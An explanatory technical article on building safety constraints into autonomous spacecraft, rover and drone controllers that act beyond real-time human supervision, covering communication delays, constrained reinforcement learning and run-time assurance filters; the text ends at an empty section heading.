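# Built-in safety constraints for autonomous controllers that act without real-time human oversight

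## Why must some machines act without a human watching?

An autonomous machine has a controller that uses an estimate of the machine's situation to choose the next command without asking a person. Usually a person can still step in. An airliner on autopilot has two pilots, and a factory robot has a stop button within someone's reach. For a smaller group of machines, nobody could learn of a problem and respond in time. These include spacecraft in the outer solar system, rovers on Mars, vehicles exploring the water under an ice shelf, and drones that have lost their radio link. The safeguards that keep such a machine from wrecking itself or hurting someone must be on board before it leaves.

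Engineers have built protections of this kind for as long as they have flown spacecraft. The newer difficulty is that some engineers want to replace hand-written control software with neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training. In *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy*, Lu, Geng and colleagues (2026) reviewed 203 papers that apply reinforcement learning, one method of training, to space missions. They found that the evidence still comes mostly from simulation.

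### The control loop

Sensors collect data about the machine and its surroundings, such as camera images, wheel rotation and the direction of the Sun. Software combines the data into a state estimate, which covers the machine's position, speed, attitude (the way it points) and health. The controller compares the estimate with the goal and picks a command. Actuators, such as motors, thrusters or the spinning wheels that turn a spacecraft, carry out the command. This changes the machine's true state, and the loop repeats, often many times a second. Because the controller works from the estimate alone, even a faultless controller can issue a disastrous command if the estimate is wrong.

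Real machines stack several control loops. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical arrangement, in which a human operator at the top states an intent and a mission planner, human or automatic, turns it into tasks. Lower layers turn the tasks into waypoints, then into positions and attitudes, and finally into thrust or wheel speeds. People are therefore usually still involved when a machine acts without a human watching. They may set its goals while its lower layers run unattended for a second, an hour or nine days.

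Most controllers in service are hand-written. An engineer decides that a rover must stop if it tilts past a certain angle, or that a spacecraft pointing left of its target should turn right in proportion to the error, and codes that rule. Another engineer can trace any command back to the line of code that produced it.

A learned controller is usually a neural network, a long formula with thousands of adjustable numbers. Training sets these numbers, commonly through reinforcement learning. Engineers build a simulation of the machine and write a reward function, which scores every step. For a satellite that has to point at a target, the score might fall as the pointing error grows and, to a lesser extent, as the satellite uses more energy. The untrained network issues more or less arbitrary commands, the simulation calculates their effects, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers so that commands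 leading to higher scores become more likely. Hobbs and colleagues estimate that training takes thousands to millions of simulations.

In the notation that Lu and colleagues use, a policy π maps each state to an action, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected return:

J = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, E is the average over everything that might happen, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The formula has no term for safety, so a danger affects the result only if both the reward function and the simulation include it.

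The finished network is often small. Hobbs and colleagues report that it usually has two to six hidden layers of 32 to 512 nodes, which a spacecraft's modest computer can run. It is also typically fixed and deterministic, so the same observation always produces the same command. Its behavior is still hard to predict because nobody can test every observation, the network has no readable rules from which to work out the untested ones, and a policy trained in a simplified simulation may fail when exposed to real sensor noise or forces that the simulation left out.

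### When can a supervisor still help?

A supervisor can prevent harm only if

time until harm > round-trip delay + time to decide

Timing starts when the hazard first appears in the machine's data. The round-trip delay is the time for that data to reach the supervisor and for a command to come back. *Fault Management Metrics*, by Johnson, Ghoshal and colleagues, describes the same problem inside a spacecraft as a race between a failure's effects and the response to it. The response includes detecting the failure, diagnosing it, deciding what to do and doing it. If the decision is made on Earth, the round-trip delay adds to the response time.

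The speed of light sets the minimum time for a reply. The last column of the table shows how far a vehicle moving at 4.2 centimetres per second would travel before the reply arrived. That is the top wheel speed of NASA's Perseverance rover, according to JPL's *Mobility* page.

| Destination | Signal, one way | Round trip | Distance covered meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | 1.3 seconds | 2.6 seconds | 11 cm |
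| Mars, closest | 3.1 minutes | 6.2 minutes | 16 m |
| Mars, farthest | about 22 minutes | about 44 minutes | 110 m |
| Jupiter | 33 to 54 minutes | 66 to 108 minutes | 170 to 270 m |
| Pluto (July 2015) | 4 hours 25 minutes | 8 hours 49 minutes | 1.3 km |

The Moon figure comes from Blanchet, Eddy and Eubanks (2026), *IP in Deep Space*, a working draft for the body that writes internet standards. The Jupiter range comes from Space.com's *How long does it take to get to Jupiter?*, and the Pluto delay from Bowman (2023), *New Horizons Mission Operations and Encounter Planning*, which covers the first Pluto flyby. The figure for Mars at its farthest comes from McBrayer, Chai and Judd, *Communication Delays, Disruptions, and Blackouts for Crewed Mars Missions*. The figure for Mars at its closest is based on the August 2003 approach, the nearest in almost 60,000 years. NASA's *Mars* (2003) puts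 the planet 55.8 million kilometres away at that approach, a distance light covers in 186 seconds. NASA's *Space Communications* gives a range of four to 24 minutes, which is a little higher at both ends than the distances given beside it imply.

Suppose a rover on Mars is driving at 0.04 metres per second towards a ledge 5 metres ahead. It will reach the edge in 125 seconds. Even when Mars is closest to Earth, a stop command arrives at least 6.2 minutes after the camera records the ledge, even if operators respond instantly. The rover would fall before the first picture of the ledge reached Earth, and the command would arrive about four minutes after the fall.

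Slowing down would satisfy the inequality, but the rover would cover much less ground. If the supervisor needs ten minutes to study the image, the rover can cover those 5 metres at no more than about 18 metres an hour when Mars is closest and about 5.5 metres an hour when it is farthest. Perseverance, which checks for hazards itself, averages roughly 110 metres an hour, according to JPL. The same ledge would be easier to avoid on the Moon. NASA says VIPER, its rover designed to look for ice near the lunar south pole, has a practical delay of six to ten seconds, which would leave a driver nearly two minutes to notice the edge and react.

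That VIPER figure is well above 2.6 seconds, and delays in practice are usually longer than the signal's travel time at the speed of light. Rovers on Mars send most of their data through orbiters, which pass overhead only at certain hours. Blanchet and colleagues report that calculated round-trip times over three months in 2024 ranged from 30 minutes to 170 hours across pairings of rover and orbiter.

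Deciding what to do can also take much longer than the signal's journey. Before New Horizons reached Pluto, its operators estimated that they would need about four days to recover the spacecraft from a fault that was new to them. A signal's round trip took less than a tenth of that time. Most of the required observations began three days before closest approach, so, as Bowman explains, the team started the encounter commands seven days before it. If a fault had occurred any later, the operators would not have had time to step in and save the observations.

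### Four ways to lose the supervisor

Distance is the only cause that no equipment can remove. Better antennas carry more data, but the data arrive no sooner.

Seawater, a planet or the Sun can block the radio link between a machine and its operators. Radio waves fade quickly in seawater, so a vehicle under an ice shelf may be a few hundred metres from its operators and still out of radio contact. In one orbit that McBrayer and colleagues studied for a crewed Mars mission, the ship could reach a northern landing site for just under eight hours at a time, with gaps of almost 17 hours when the planet blocked the signal. About every 26 months the Sun comes between Earth and Mars, and they expect every crewed mission to lose contact with Earth for two to three weeks. A relay station well to the side of the Earth–Sun line could carry messages around the Sun, but the detour would add some five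 minutes each way.

A spacecraft's own design can also interrupt contact with Earth. New Horizons could not aim its instruments and communicate with Earth at the same time, and it spent 22 hours of the Pluto flyby out of contact, according to Johns Hopkins APL (2020), which ran the mission.

Planners can predict most of these gaps and prepare for them, but a link can also fail without warning when a transmitter breaks, another signal drowns it out, or a drone banks and points its antenna the wrong way. The onboard software cannot tell from silence alone whether the radio has failed or the operator has nothing to send. Designers therefore have the ground station transmit a regular signal, and the software treats the link as lost if that signal is missing for a fixed number of seconds. If the wait is too short, the machine abandons its task at every brief interruption, but if it is too long,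 the machine keeps flying with nobody in charge.

The remaining cause is that some events are over before a person can react, even one sitting in the machine. A jet flying at 250 metres per second towards a hillside 500 metres away will hit it in two seconds, and the pilot may need most of that time to work out what is wrong. Onboard software reacts faster, but NASA's software engineering handbook acknowledges that not every fault leading to a catastrophe can be detected or isolated in time to prevent it.

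### Degrees of human involvement

In direct remote control, a human does the controller's job by watching a screen and moving a stick. This tolerates very little delay. In an experiment reported in *Quantifying Operational Constraints of Low-Latency Telerobotics for Planetary Surface Operations* (2017), people explored a Moon-like site through a rover's video feed. Exploration took 150% longer when the delay rose from at most 0.4 seconds to 2.6 seconds, the time a signal takes to travel to the Moon and back. NASA's *Lunar Terrain Vehicle (LTV) Remote Teleoperation Studies Under Four Lunar Communication Latencies* grew out of concern that a delay of several seconds could also get a remotely driven rover damaged or lost.

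Under supervised control, the machine does more of the work, but a human can see what it is doing and intervene in time to change the outcome. VIPER's drivers are to send the rover forward about 4.5 metres at a time. Its cameras show the ground about 10 metres ahead, Aerospace America reported, so the drivers can inspect the ground for each step before the rover takes it. This supervision depends on the rover's link to Earth, and if VIPER drives behind a crater rim that blocks the link, the mission is over, according to the same article.

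Delegation means that people set the task and its limits beforehand and learn the result afterwards. Juno orbits Jupiter, some 45 light-minutes away. According to SwRI's *Communications System* page, nobody can steer it in real time, and it follows lists of instructions from Earth. The main list for New Horizons covered nine days, and the spacecraft's operators built 20 versions of it and rehearsed it twice in flight, in 2012 and 2013. They also prepared an alternative in which the spacecraft would fly antenna first, using the dish as a shield against dust, and chose between the two using images examined twelve days before the flyby. Mars rover teams work in a similar way from day to day. Anthropic reports that in December 2025 they sent Perseverance two routes that an AI model had drafted and engineers had checked.

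NASA slides on remotely operated robots group them by round-trip communication delay: under two seconds for robots at the International Space Station, six to 15 seconds for VIPER, and 20 to 40 minutes for Mars rovers, which work from command sequences. Whether a human can intervene in time also depends on how quickly a hazard causes harm. Operators on Earth can supervise a Mars rover's battery as it loses charge over several days, but the same rover could drive off a ledge before they could intervene.

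### Three kinds of protection

For hazards like the ledge, designers can build protection into the controller's training objective, into limits on its commands, or into a fallback, the behaviour that takes over when the machine can no longer pursue its task safely. Protection in the objective is usually a soft constraint, which penalises violations but allows them to be traded against other goals. If a simulated rover loses 10 points for tilting too far and earns 15 for taking the shortcut across the slope, training favours the shortcut. Lu and colleagues write that such penalties can encourage compliance "without enforcing a hard bound". A hard constraint is a limit that the machine must never violate, whatever the gain. One way to impose it is run-time assurance, a separate mechanism that checks each command and replaces the unsafe ones, so that the rover stays off the slope however many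 points the shortcut earns. The check still relies on the state estimate, so a fatal command can pass if the sensors place the ledge 10 metres away when it is 5. The best-known fallback is a spacecraft's safe mode, in which Juno, for example, turns its solar arrays towards the Sun and waits for instructions.

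## Can safety be built into what a controller is trained to pursue?

The return that training maximises has no term for safety, so the simplest remedy is to add one. Engineers define a cost c, a number that rises above zero whenever the machine does something dangerous, and subtract it from the reward:

r′ = r − λc

The penalty weight λ sets how much reward one unit of cost cancels. Suppose a shortcut earns a rover 5 extra points but carries a 1% chance of destroying it, and destruction has a cost of 1. With λ at 400, the risk subtracts 4 points on average, so the shortcut still gains a point and training favours it. With λ at 600, it subtracts 6, and training favours the longer route.

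A penalty above 500 outweighs the gain from the shortcut, but only if the simulation has the odds right. If it puts the chance of loss at 0.5%, a penalty of 600 takes away 3 points on average, and the rover learns to take a shortcut that the true odds would have ruled out. A much larger penalty leaves more room for error, but it can also teach a machine to do nothing useful. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated four-legged robot to run in a wide circle while staying inside a narrower safe region. With a penalty weight of 1, the robot collected its reward but spent far too much time outside the safe region. With a weight of 5, it largely stayed inside but never learned to earn any reward.

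A well-chosen penalty can work. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid robot to squat without dropping below a set height. An ordinary penalty with a suitable weight did about as well as their more elaborate method. But the right weight depended heavily on the task, and they saw no clear way to choose it in advance. When they trained a small drone to dodge obstacles, raising the penalties made training unstable.

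### A budget for harm

A constrained Markov decision process keeps reward and cost apart. ("Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action.) Engineers state how much cost they will tolerate, and the training algorithm works out the exchange rate:

maximise J(π)

subject to J_C(π) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d

J is still the expected return, J_C is the expected cumulative cost of policy π, and d is the budget. A problem can have several costs, each with its own budget. For a satellite, one cost might measure propellant use and another the time its camera spends pointing too near the Sun. Lu and colleagues found that spacecraft researchers have used this formulation for debris avoidance, attitude control and lunar rover planning.

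The most common way to solve such a problem is to turn it back into a penalty whose weight changes during training. The method takes its name from the Lagrangian, a standard device for optimising under a constraint:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

Training then repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy many times in simulation and estimate its average cost.
2. Raise λ if the cost is over budget and lower it if the cost is under budget, but never below zero: λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)), where η sets the size of the change.
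3. Adjust the policy to earn more of the combined score, r − λc.

If the budget is 25, the measured cost is 40 and η is 0.1, λ rises by 1.5. If the next policy has a measured cost of 20, λ falls by 0.5. The method is appealing partly because costs add up over time just as rewards do, so ordinary reinforcement learning can handle the combined score (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024, *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*).

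The weakness is that λ reacts only after a violation. In the circle-running task, the robot under Lagrangian training kept roughly within its limit until it learned to run, when its violations rose faster than λ could adjust. Achiam and colleagues also tried starting λ at 1,000, which kept the simplest robot within its limit but could cut the reward substantially. λ can also overshoot, making the policy swing between too cautious and too reckless, a problem that *CSPO* (2026) aims to reduce.

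Achiam and colleagues instead proposed constrained policy optimisation, which tries to keep every intermediate policy within budget. The algorithm uses a batch of simulated runs to estimate how small changes to the network's parameters would affect reward and cost. It considers only policies that behave much like the current one, a set called the trust region, because the estimates are unreliable for other policies. It then picks the policy with the highest predicted reward among those whose predicted cost is within budget. If there are none, it ignores reward for that update and takes the step that reduces cost fastest. Finally, it checks the proposed step against the sampled data and shrinks it until the estimates satisfy the limits.

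The method comes with a proven bound on how far one update can overshoot:

J_C(new policy) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γε / (1 − γ)²

Here δ is the size of the trust region, and ε is the largest change in expected future cost from following the new policy instead of the old one for one step, in any state. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the permitted overshoot is about 1,400 times ε, which is too loose to rely on for a spacecraft. The measured behaviour was much better than this bound, and in the simpler tasks the cost settled almost exactly at the limit.

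### What an average can hide

A policy that meets its budget may still be unacceptable, because the budget strictly limits the average cost but a single run can exceed it. Suppose policy A has a cost of 0 in 99 of every 100 runs and a cost of 10 in the other. Its average cost is 0.1, which satisfies a budget of 0.1. If a cost of 10 means a lost spacecraft, policy A meets the budget despite a 1% chance of losing the spacecraft on each run. Policy B, which slightly overheats a component and has a cost of 0.1 in every run, has the same average.

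Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, distinguishes the two policies because it averages the costs of only the worst share of runs. In the worst 5 of policy A's 100 runs, the costs are 10, 0, 0, 0 and 0, which average 2. The table applies four kinds of constraint to both policies, assuming that each run's entire cost falls on a single step.

| Constraint | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost of at most 0.1 | 0.1, passes | 0.1, passes |
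| Average over the worst 5% of runs of at most 0.1 | 2, fails | 0.1, passes |
| At most 1% of runs with any cost | 1%, passes | 100%, fails |
| Cost of at most 0.1 at every step of every run | 10, fails | 0.1, passes |

*TRC* (2023) combines CVaR with trust-region updates like those in constrained policy optimisation. CVaR still depends on how much of the tail it covers. If a disaster with a cost of 10 strikes once in 10,000 runs, the worst 1% of runs average only 0.1, so averaging again obscures the disaster. Engineers can narrow the tail to the worst 0.01%, but then training needs tens of thousands of runs to gather even a few examples.

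The third row of the table is a chance constraint, which limits the probability that a run contains any violation. Mestres and colleagues show that a cost budget can guarantee this limit, though the two are not equivalent. If the cost counts unsafe steps, without discounting later ones, the probability of at least one unsafe step cannot exceed the expected number of them. A budget of 0.01 therefore ensures that at most 1% of runs contain a violation. The budget is stricter than the 1% limit. A policy that takes ten unsafe steps in 0.5% of runs and none in the rest meets the limit, but its average of 0.05 unsafe steps per run exceeds the budget. Mestres and colleagues trained with a cost budget anyway, because learning tended to stall when they used the chance constraint directly. One pass-or-fail result for a whole run gives the algorithm little information about which command to change.

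Per-step constraints are the strictest of the four:

P[c(s_t, a_t) ≤ ξ] = 1 for every step t

The cost of action a_t in state s_t must stay under the threshold ξ at every step, with probability 1, so safe runs cannot offset a violation in another run. Wachi and colleagues link this version to planetary exploration and medical treatment, where even the learning phase may have to be safe. The constraint is hard to satisfy. A rover already sliding down a slope may have no acceptable command left, so it has to avoid the slope entirely. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) has the weaker goal of satisfying per-step limits with high probability. Over a long mission, that probability has to be very high. A machine that is safe at each step with probability 99.9% has only a 37% chance of completing 1,000 independent steps without a violation.

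### Harms that nobody listed

All these methods require someone to specify which outcomes the controller should avoid. A rover's designers might penalise collisions and steep tilts but forget that its wheels can crush a patch of ice that scientists wanted to sample. Side-effect penalties are meant to cover such omissions by discouraging the machine from changing its surroundings more than it needs to. To use them, designers have to choose a baseline to compare the world with and a way to measure the difference.

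Using the world's starting state as the baseline for a side-effect penalty gives the machine a reason to prevent changes it should leave alone. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) gives the example of a human eating food, which a badly designed penalty would lead the machine to stop because it is irreversible. The paper instead compares each step with what would have followed if the machine had done nothing at that step. The penalty grows with the number of states that the machine could have reached from the baseline but no longer can. Crushing the ice, for instance, rules out every later state in which the sample is intact.

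Attainable utility preservation generalises the idea. The designers give the machine N auxiliary goals and penalise any action a that changes how well it could pursue them, compared with the null action ∅:

penalty = (1/N) Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Qᵢ is the return the machine could expect on goal i after taking that action in state s. The rationale, according to *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), is that an action with large effects on many auxiliary goals probably has a large effect on the true objective too.

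Both penalties assume that doing nothing is harmless. This is usually true for a parked rover, but a drone that sends no power to its motors falls. Staying in the air then counts as a side effect, because it changes the outcome compared with doing nothing. The machine must also observe its surroundings well enough to predict which options its actions would rule out.

Early tests used small grid worlds with one possible side effect per level. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder test, a game in which patterns of living cells keep spreading after the player disturbs them. It concluded that existing penalties needed more research before they could handle large, changing environments. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) applied attainable utility preservation to that game, using a single auxiliary goal that the software derived from random exploration. The agent completed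 its tasks and avoided many side effects. This is encouraging, but a game is very different from a planet's surface, and *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) still judged the methods limited to relatively simple environments.

Another response to unlisted harms is a satisficing objective, which gives no extra reward once the result is good enough. If a rover needs 20 points for a successful day and the safe route earns 20, the 5 points from the shortcut add nothing. This approach assumes that the danger comes mainly from optimizing an imperfect objective too far. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) cites two models of how that can happen, one by El-Mhamdi and Hoang and the other by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell.

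The satisficing rover has no reason to avoid the shortcut either, since both routes earn the full score. A variant called quantilisation addresses this by tying the machine's choices to a trusted reference policy. The machine ranks the actions that the reference policy might take and picks at random from the best tenth. An action that the reference policy would take once in 10,000 decisions is then chosen at most once in 1,000. This helps only if the reference policy is safe, and the protection weakens as the machine picks from a smaller top fraction. The case for both designs is so far mostly theoretical.

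### Would a correct objective make an outer limit unnecessary?

An optimist could argue that a good enough objective makes any separate limit on the controller's commands unnecessary. If the cost function covers every harm, the budget is zero and training finds the best policy, the controller will never choose a dangerous command when a safe one exists. A safety filter, which checks commands during operation, could then only make the controller's choices worse.

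In theory, safety can be built into what a controller is trained to pursue. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) proved in *SB-TRPO* that an idealised version of their training method reaches zero safety cost in any problem with finitely many states and actions where zero cost is possible, and that it earns the highest reward available at that cost. The argument fails in practice because engineers can rarely be sure that its conditions hold.

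Designers can get the costs wrong. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) uses the term specification error for a hazard that is missing from the reward, cost or constraint. A rover trained to avoid tilting but not soft sand can keep its tilt cost at zero and still dig itself in. A cost can also have the wrong shape. In one task from *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a walking robot incurs a higher cost the deeper its foot lands in a hazard zone, so clipping the edge adds little cost. That is sensible if the hazard is mud, but would be disastrous if it were a crevasse.

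Tomilin and colleagues reply that explicit constraints at least spare designers from balancing safety against performance by hand. That is true, but the designers still have to identify the hazards. A separate filter has the same problem if the same people write it from the same list of hazards.

Rare events cause trouble even when the cost function is right. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) gives a small example of a controller that trains inside a learned model of its world. The safe action has reward 0 and cost 0, the unsafe action has reward 1 and cost 1, and the cost budget is 0. The data used to build the model happen to contain no instance of the harm, so the model predicts a cost of 0 for both actions. Real trials show that the policy is over budget, so λ, the weight on cost, rises. But inside the model the unsafe action scores 1 − λ × 0 and the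 safe action scores 0 − λ × 0, so training favors the unsafe action however large λ becomes.

A harm that occurs in one run out of 10,000 has about a 90% chance of never appearing in 1,000 training runs. One response is to learn more from the dangers that training does encounter. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, identify underestimating future harm as a key cause of violations during training. Their algorithm stores unsafe states and adds a penalty when the policy returns to similar ones, which significantly reduced violations in their experiments. Achiam and colleagues had earlier penalized the policy for approaching danger as well as reaching it, by adding the predicted probability of entering an unsafe state soon to the penalty. Both techniques need some experience of the danger, or a simulation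 that deliberately includes it.

Conditions can also change after training. A spacecraft grows lighter as it burns propellant, and its moving parts wear. The clearest measurement of how such changes affect trained constraints comes from medicine. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) used eight constrained algorithms to train policies that recommend insulin doses and meals to simulated diabetes patients, then tested the policies on patients absent from training. For seven of the algorithms, the share of time spent in the healthy glucose range was 8 to 13 percentage points lower for the new patients. For the eighth, it was slightly higher, but it had been below 40% even for the training patients.

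This was a severe test, because each policy had trained on a single patient and engineers would normally vary the simulation far more. Mestres and colleagues randomised friction, disturbances and sensor errors before moving their policies to real robots. *TCRL* (2026) goes further and replaces the average-cost constraint with one on the worst case, training the policy against an adversary that corrupts its observations within set bounds. Such methods prepare a controller for the range of changes its designers chose, and a larger change can still make it fail. Kwon and colleagues recovered part of the loss, gaining up to 14 points, by adding a separate check on the recommendations during operation.

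### How often do trained policies still break their constraints?

Whether safety can be built in through training depends heavily on what counts as a violation. Tomilin and colleagues compared methods on eight simulated robot tasks at three levels of difficulty, and called a policy safe if its average cost per episode stayed below 25. A plain reward penalty met that standard on 88% of tasks at the easiest level, 38% at the middle level and 25% at the hardest. PPO-Lagrangian, which combines the Lagrangian method with a widely used learning algorithm called PPO, met it on 88%, 100% and 100%, although its rewards were low. This is good evidence that constrained training is better than a simple penalty at keeping average cost under a limit. It is much weaker evidence about avoiding accidents, since a robot that exceeded its speed limit on 24 steps of every episode would pass.

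The constrained methods did worse when they learned from camera images. They gave up reward and still did not reliably stay within the limit, which is discouraging for machines that have to find hazards by sight.

Wagner and colleagues set the limit on safety violations at zero and counted the episodes that had none. They compared their method with ten others on seven simulated tasks. The table gives the share of violation-free episodes for four of the methods on four of the tasks. In Car Circle, a car drives in circles inside a boundary. In the two Goal tasks, a robot drives to targets among hazards, and in Hopper Velocity, a one-legged robot must stay below a speed limit.

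| Method | Car Circle | Point Goal | Car Goal | Hopper Velocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 86% | 47% | 45% | 58% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 81% | 79% | 75% | 60% |
| Constrained policy optimisation | 99% | 86% | 82% | 100% |
| SB-TRPO (Wagner and colleagues) | 99% | 68% | 66% | 100% |

Constrained policy optimisation avoided hazards largely by failing to do the job, which makes it look the safest of the four. Its average reward was below zero on both Goal tasks. SB-TRPO earned a positive reward but had a violation in about a third of episodes. *CAPSULE* (2026) reports the opposite failure on another hopping task, where TRPO-Lagrangian had the most violations of any method tested and earned higher rewards because it ignored the constraints.

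Researchers in the field can fairly answer that these benchmarks are meant to be difficult and that the theory is improving. Mestres and colleagues proved that, if training starts from a safe policy, their method keeps the policy close to satisfying the constraint throughout training with high probability, provided that each update uses enough simulated runs. The number of runs needed can be very large. For a network with 10,000 adjustable numbers, an error margin of 0.01 and a 0.1% chance of failure per update, the formula gives about 3.5 billion runs per update if the estimates from each run lie between −1 and 1.

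Their experiments did not meet that condition, as they acknowledge, and they had no tight bounds on the errors that their practical shortcuts introduced. The trained policies still behaved more safely than the guarantee required, and they worked on a real humanoid and a real drone without further training. But the evidence for their safety comes from tests, because the proof does not cover the policies that the robots ran.

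Wagner and colleagues attribute the violations that remain on the harder tasks partly to sparse cost signals and noisy estimates from limited samples, problems that all the methods share. They recommend pairing their method with safeguards that operate after deployment.

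## How does a hard limit on a controller's commands work?

One such safeguard, run-time assurance, places a check between the controller and the actuators. At each step, the primary controller proposes the command that best serves its task, and the check predicts where that command would take the machine. If the machine would stay safe, the check passes the command through unchanged. Otherwise, it alters the command or replaces it with one from a backup controller.

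The check needs only the state estimate and the proposed command. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues explain in their tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2022) that the primary controller can therefore be a neural network, ordinary software or a human pilot. A larger network doesn't make the check harder to verify, and engineers don't have to verify the check again each time they retrain the network. Hobbs and colleagues still want some confidence in the primary controller. A machine with several layers of control can have a check at each layer. On an uncrewed aircraft, for example, separate checks can cover the task list, the waypoints, the guidance commands and the innermost loop that keeps the aircraft stable.

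### Safe now and safe later

Suppose a vehicle is moving in a straight line towards a wall. The wall is at position 0, so a vehicle 8 metres short of it is at position −8. The vehicle can accelerate or brake at up to 1 metre per second squared, so its acceleration is between −1 and 1. The only rule is that it must not hit the wall.

At 8 metres, the vehicle obeys the rule at any speed, because it has not hit anything. But a vehicle moving at speed v needs v²/2 metres to stop. At 5 m/s that is 12.5 metres, so the crash is already certain. The safe set leaves out such states. It contains only those from which the vehicle can keep obeying the rule for all future time. For a vehicle approaching the wall, the test is whether this number is at least zero:

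h = −2(position) − (speed)²

The formula subtracts twice the stopping distance from twice the distance left. At 8 metres from the wall, h = 16 − v², so the highest safe speed is 4 m/s. A vehicle that is standing still or moving away is safe anywhere short of the wall.

The safe set depends on what the machine can do next. If the brakes were half as strong, stopping would take v² metres, and the highest safe speed at 8 metres would be about 2.8 m/s.

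Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023) point out in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* that the popular method of simulating the primary controller for a few seconds and stepping in only if it would break the rule does not guarantee safety. Suppose the vehicle is 8 metres from the wall at 3 m/s and the primary controller requests full thrust. A one-second simulation ends 4.5 metres from the wall at 4 m/s, so the command passes. But stopping from there takes 8 metres, so the vehicle will hit the wall. A longer simulation would catch this case, but a faster vehicle could still pass the test when it was too late to brake.

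### Cutting a command by just enough

A safety filter changes an unsafe command as little as possible. The usual way to build one is with a control barrier function, which is a measure of safety, such as h, that some available command can always keep from falling too fast. The filter enforces this condition:

(rate of change of h) + k·h ≥ 0

The designers choose a positive rate constant k. When h is large, the condition lets it fall quickly. As h approaches zero, the permitted rate of fall also approaches zero, so the vehicle cannot leave the safe set.

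For the vehicle, calculus gives the rate of change of h as −2v(1 + a), where a is the acceleration. At each step the filter solves a small optimisation problem:

minimise (a − requested a)²

subject to −2v(1 + a) + k·h ≥ 0 and −1 ≤ a ≤ 1

With k = 1, the condition becomes a ≤ h/(2v) − 1. The table shows the result at 8 metres when the primary controller commands full thrust (a = 1).

| Speed | h | Highest acceleration the condition permits | Command sent |
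|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s | 12 | 2 | 1 (unchanged) |
| 3 m/s | 7 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| 3.5 m/s | 3.75 | −0.46 | −0.46 |
| 4 m/s | 0 | −1 | −1 (full braking) |

The rate constant sets how early the filter acts. At 3 m/s, a value of 0.5 would make the vehicle brake at 0.42, while a value of 5 would allow full thrust. Hobbs and colleagues describe the choice as between intervening gradually, well inside the safe set, and intervening abruptly near its edge.

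The same method works for a spacecraft with several thrusters and several limits. For the systems the tutorial covers, each limit becomes a linear inequality in the commands, and the result is a quadratic program, which computers solve quickly. The method needs a measure of safety whose rate of change depends on the present command. Distance to the wall alone would not work, because its rate of change is the speed, which the present command has not yet altered. The formula for h avoids this problem by including speed. *Run Time Assurance for Simultaneous Constraint Satisfaction During Spacecraft Attitude Maneuvering* (McQuinn, Hamilton and colleagues, 2024) describes another solution for limits on where a spacecraft points, which is to differentiate the limit again until the command appears.

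### What one metre of error does

Suppose the state estimate puts the vehicle 8 metres from the wall at 4 m/s, but the true distance is 7 metres. The filter calculates h = 0 and correctly commands full braking. The vehicle needs 8 metres to stop and has only 7, so it hits the wall at about 1.4 m/s. The true value of h was −2, and no command could have prevented the crash.

If the designers know that the distance estimate is never wrong by more than 1 metre, they can subtract that metre before calculating:

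h = 2(estimated distance − 1) − (speed)²

At an estimated distance of 8 metres, the highest permitted speed falls from 4 to about 3.7 m/s, so the vehicle can stop within 7 metres. If the estimate jumps from 9 metres to 7 while the true distance is 8, the new value of h can be negative, and no available acceleration satisfies the filter's condition. The software must then brake fully by default. Full braking is enough because the vehicle is still inside the true safe set.

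Designers can treat uncertain forces the same way, by requiring the condition to hold for every disturbance within a stated range. But a margin covers only the error they planned for. At 3.7 m/s, the vehicle would still hit the wall if the error were 2 metres.

### Switching to a backup controller

The Simplex architecture, an alternative to filtering, replaces the whole command. It has a monitor that detects imminent violations, a simple backup controller and a switch. Suppose the vehicle is 8 metres from the wall at 3.9 m/s, and its primary controller commands full thrust for the next tenth of a second. That would put the vehicle 7.6 metres from the wall at 4 m/s, outside the safe set, so the switch selects the backup controller, which brakes as hard as it can.

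Near the edge of the safe set, control may switch between the two controllers many times a second, which wears out actuators. A latched switch avoids this by keeping the backup controller active until a release condition is met, such as a fixed time passing or the system reaching a particular position. Some designs wait for a human to return control to the main controller. For a spacecraft near Jupiter, that would mean waiting at least one round-trip signal delay each time.

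Both approaches need a way to tell whether a state is safe. In the wall example, engineers can work out the whole safe set in advance and store it as a formula. For a machine with many interacting variables, this calculation may be impossible or may find only a small part of the safe set.

The alternative is to test states one at a time by simulating the backup manoeuvre on board. The designers identify a few states that are safe indefinitely, such as standing still short of the wall. The software simulates the backup controller from the state the proposed command would produce. The command passes only if the simulated vehicle obeys every rule on the way and ends in one of those safe states. In the example above, a vehicle that brakes fully from 4 m/s, 7.6 metres from the wall, would need 0.4 metres more than it has to stop, so the command fails. The automatic ground-collision avoidance system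 on the F-16 fighter works on this principle.

Simulation avoids the difficult advance calculation, but noise and model errors have more time to grow when the simulated manoeuvre is long. The software also checks only a finite number of points along the way, so it can miss a brief violation between two of them.

### Four designs on the same spacecraft

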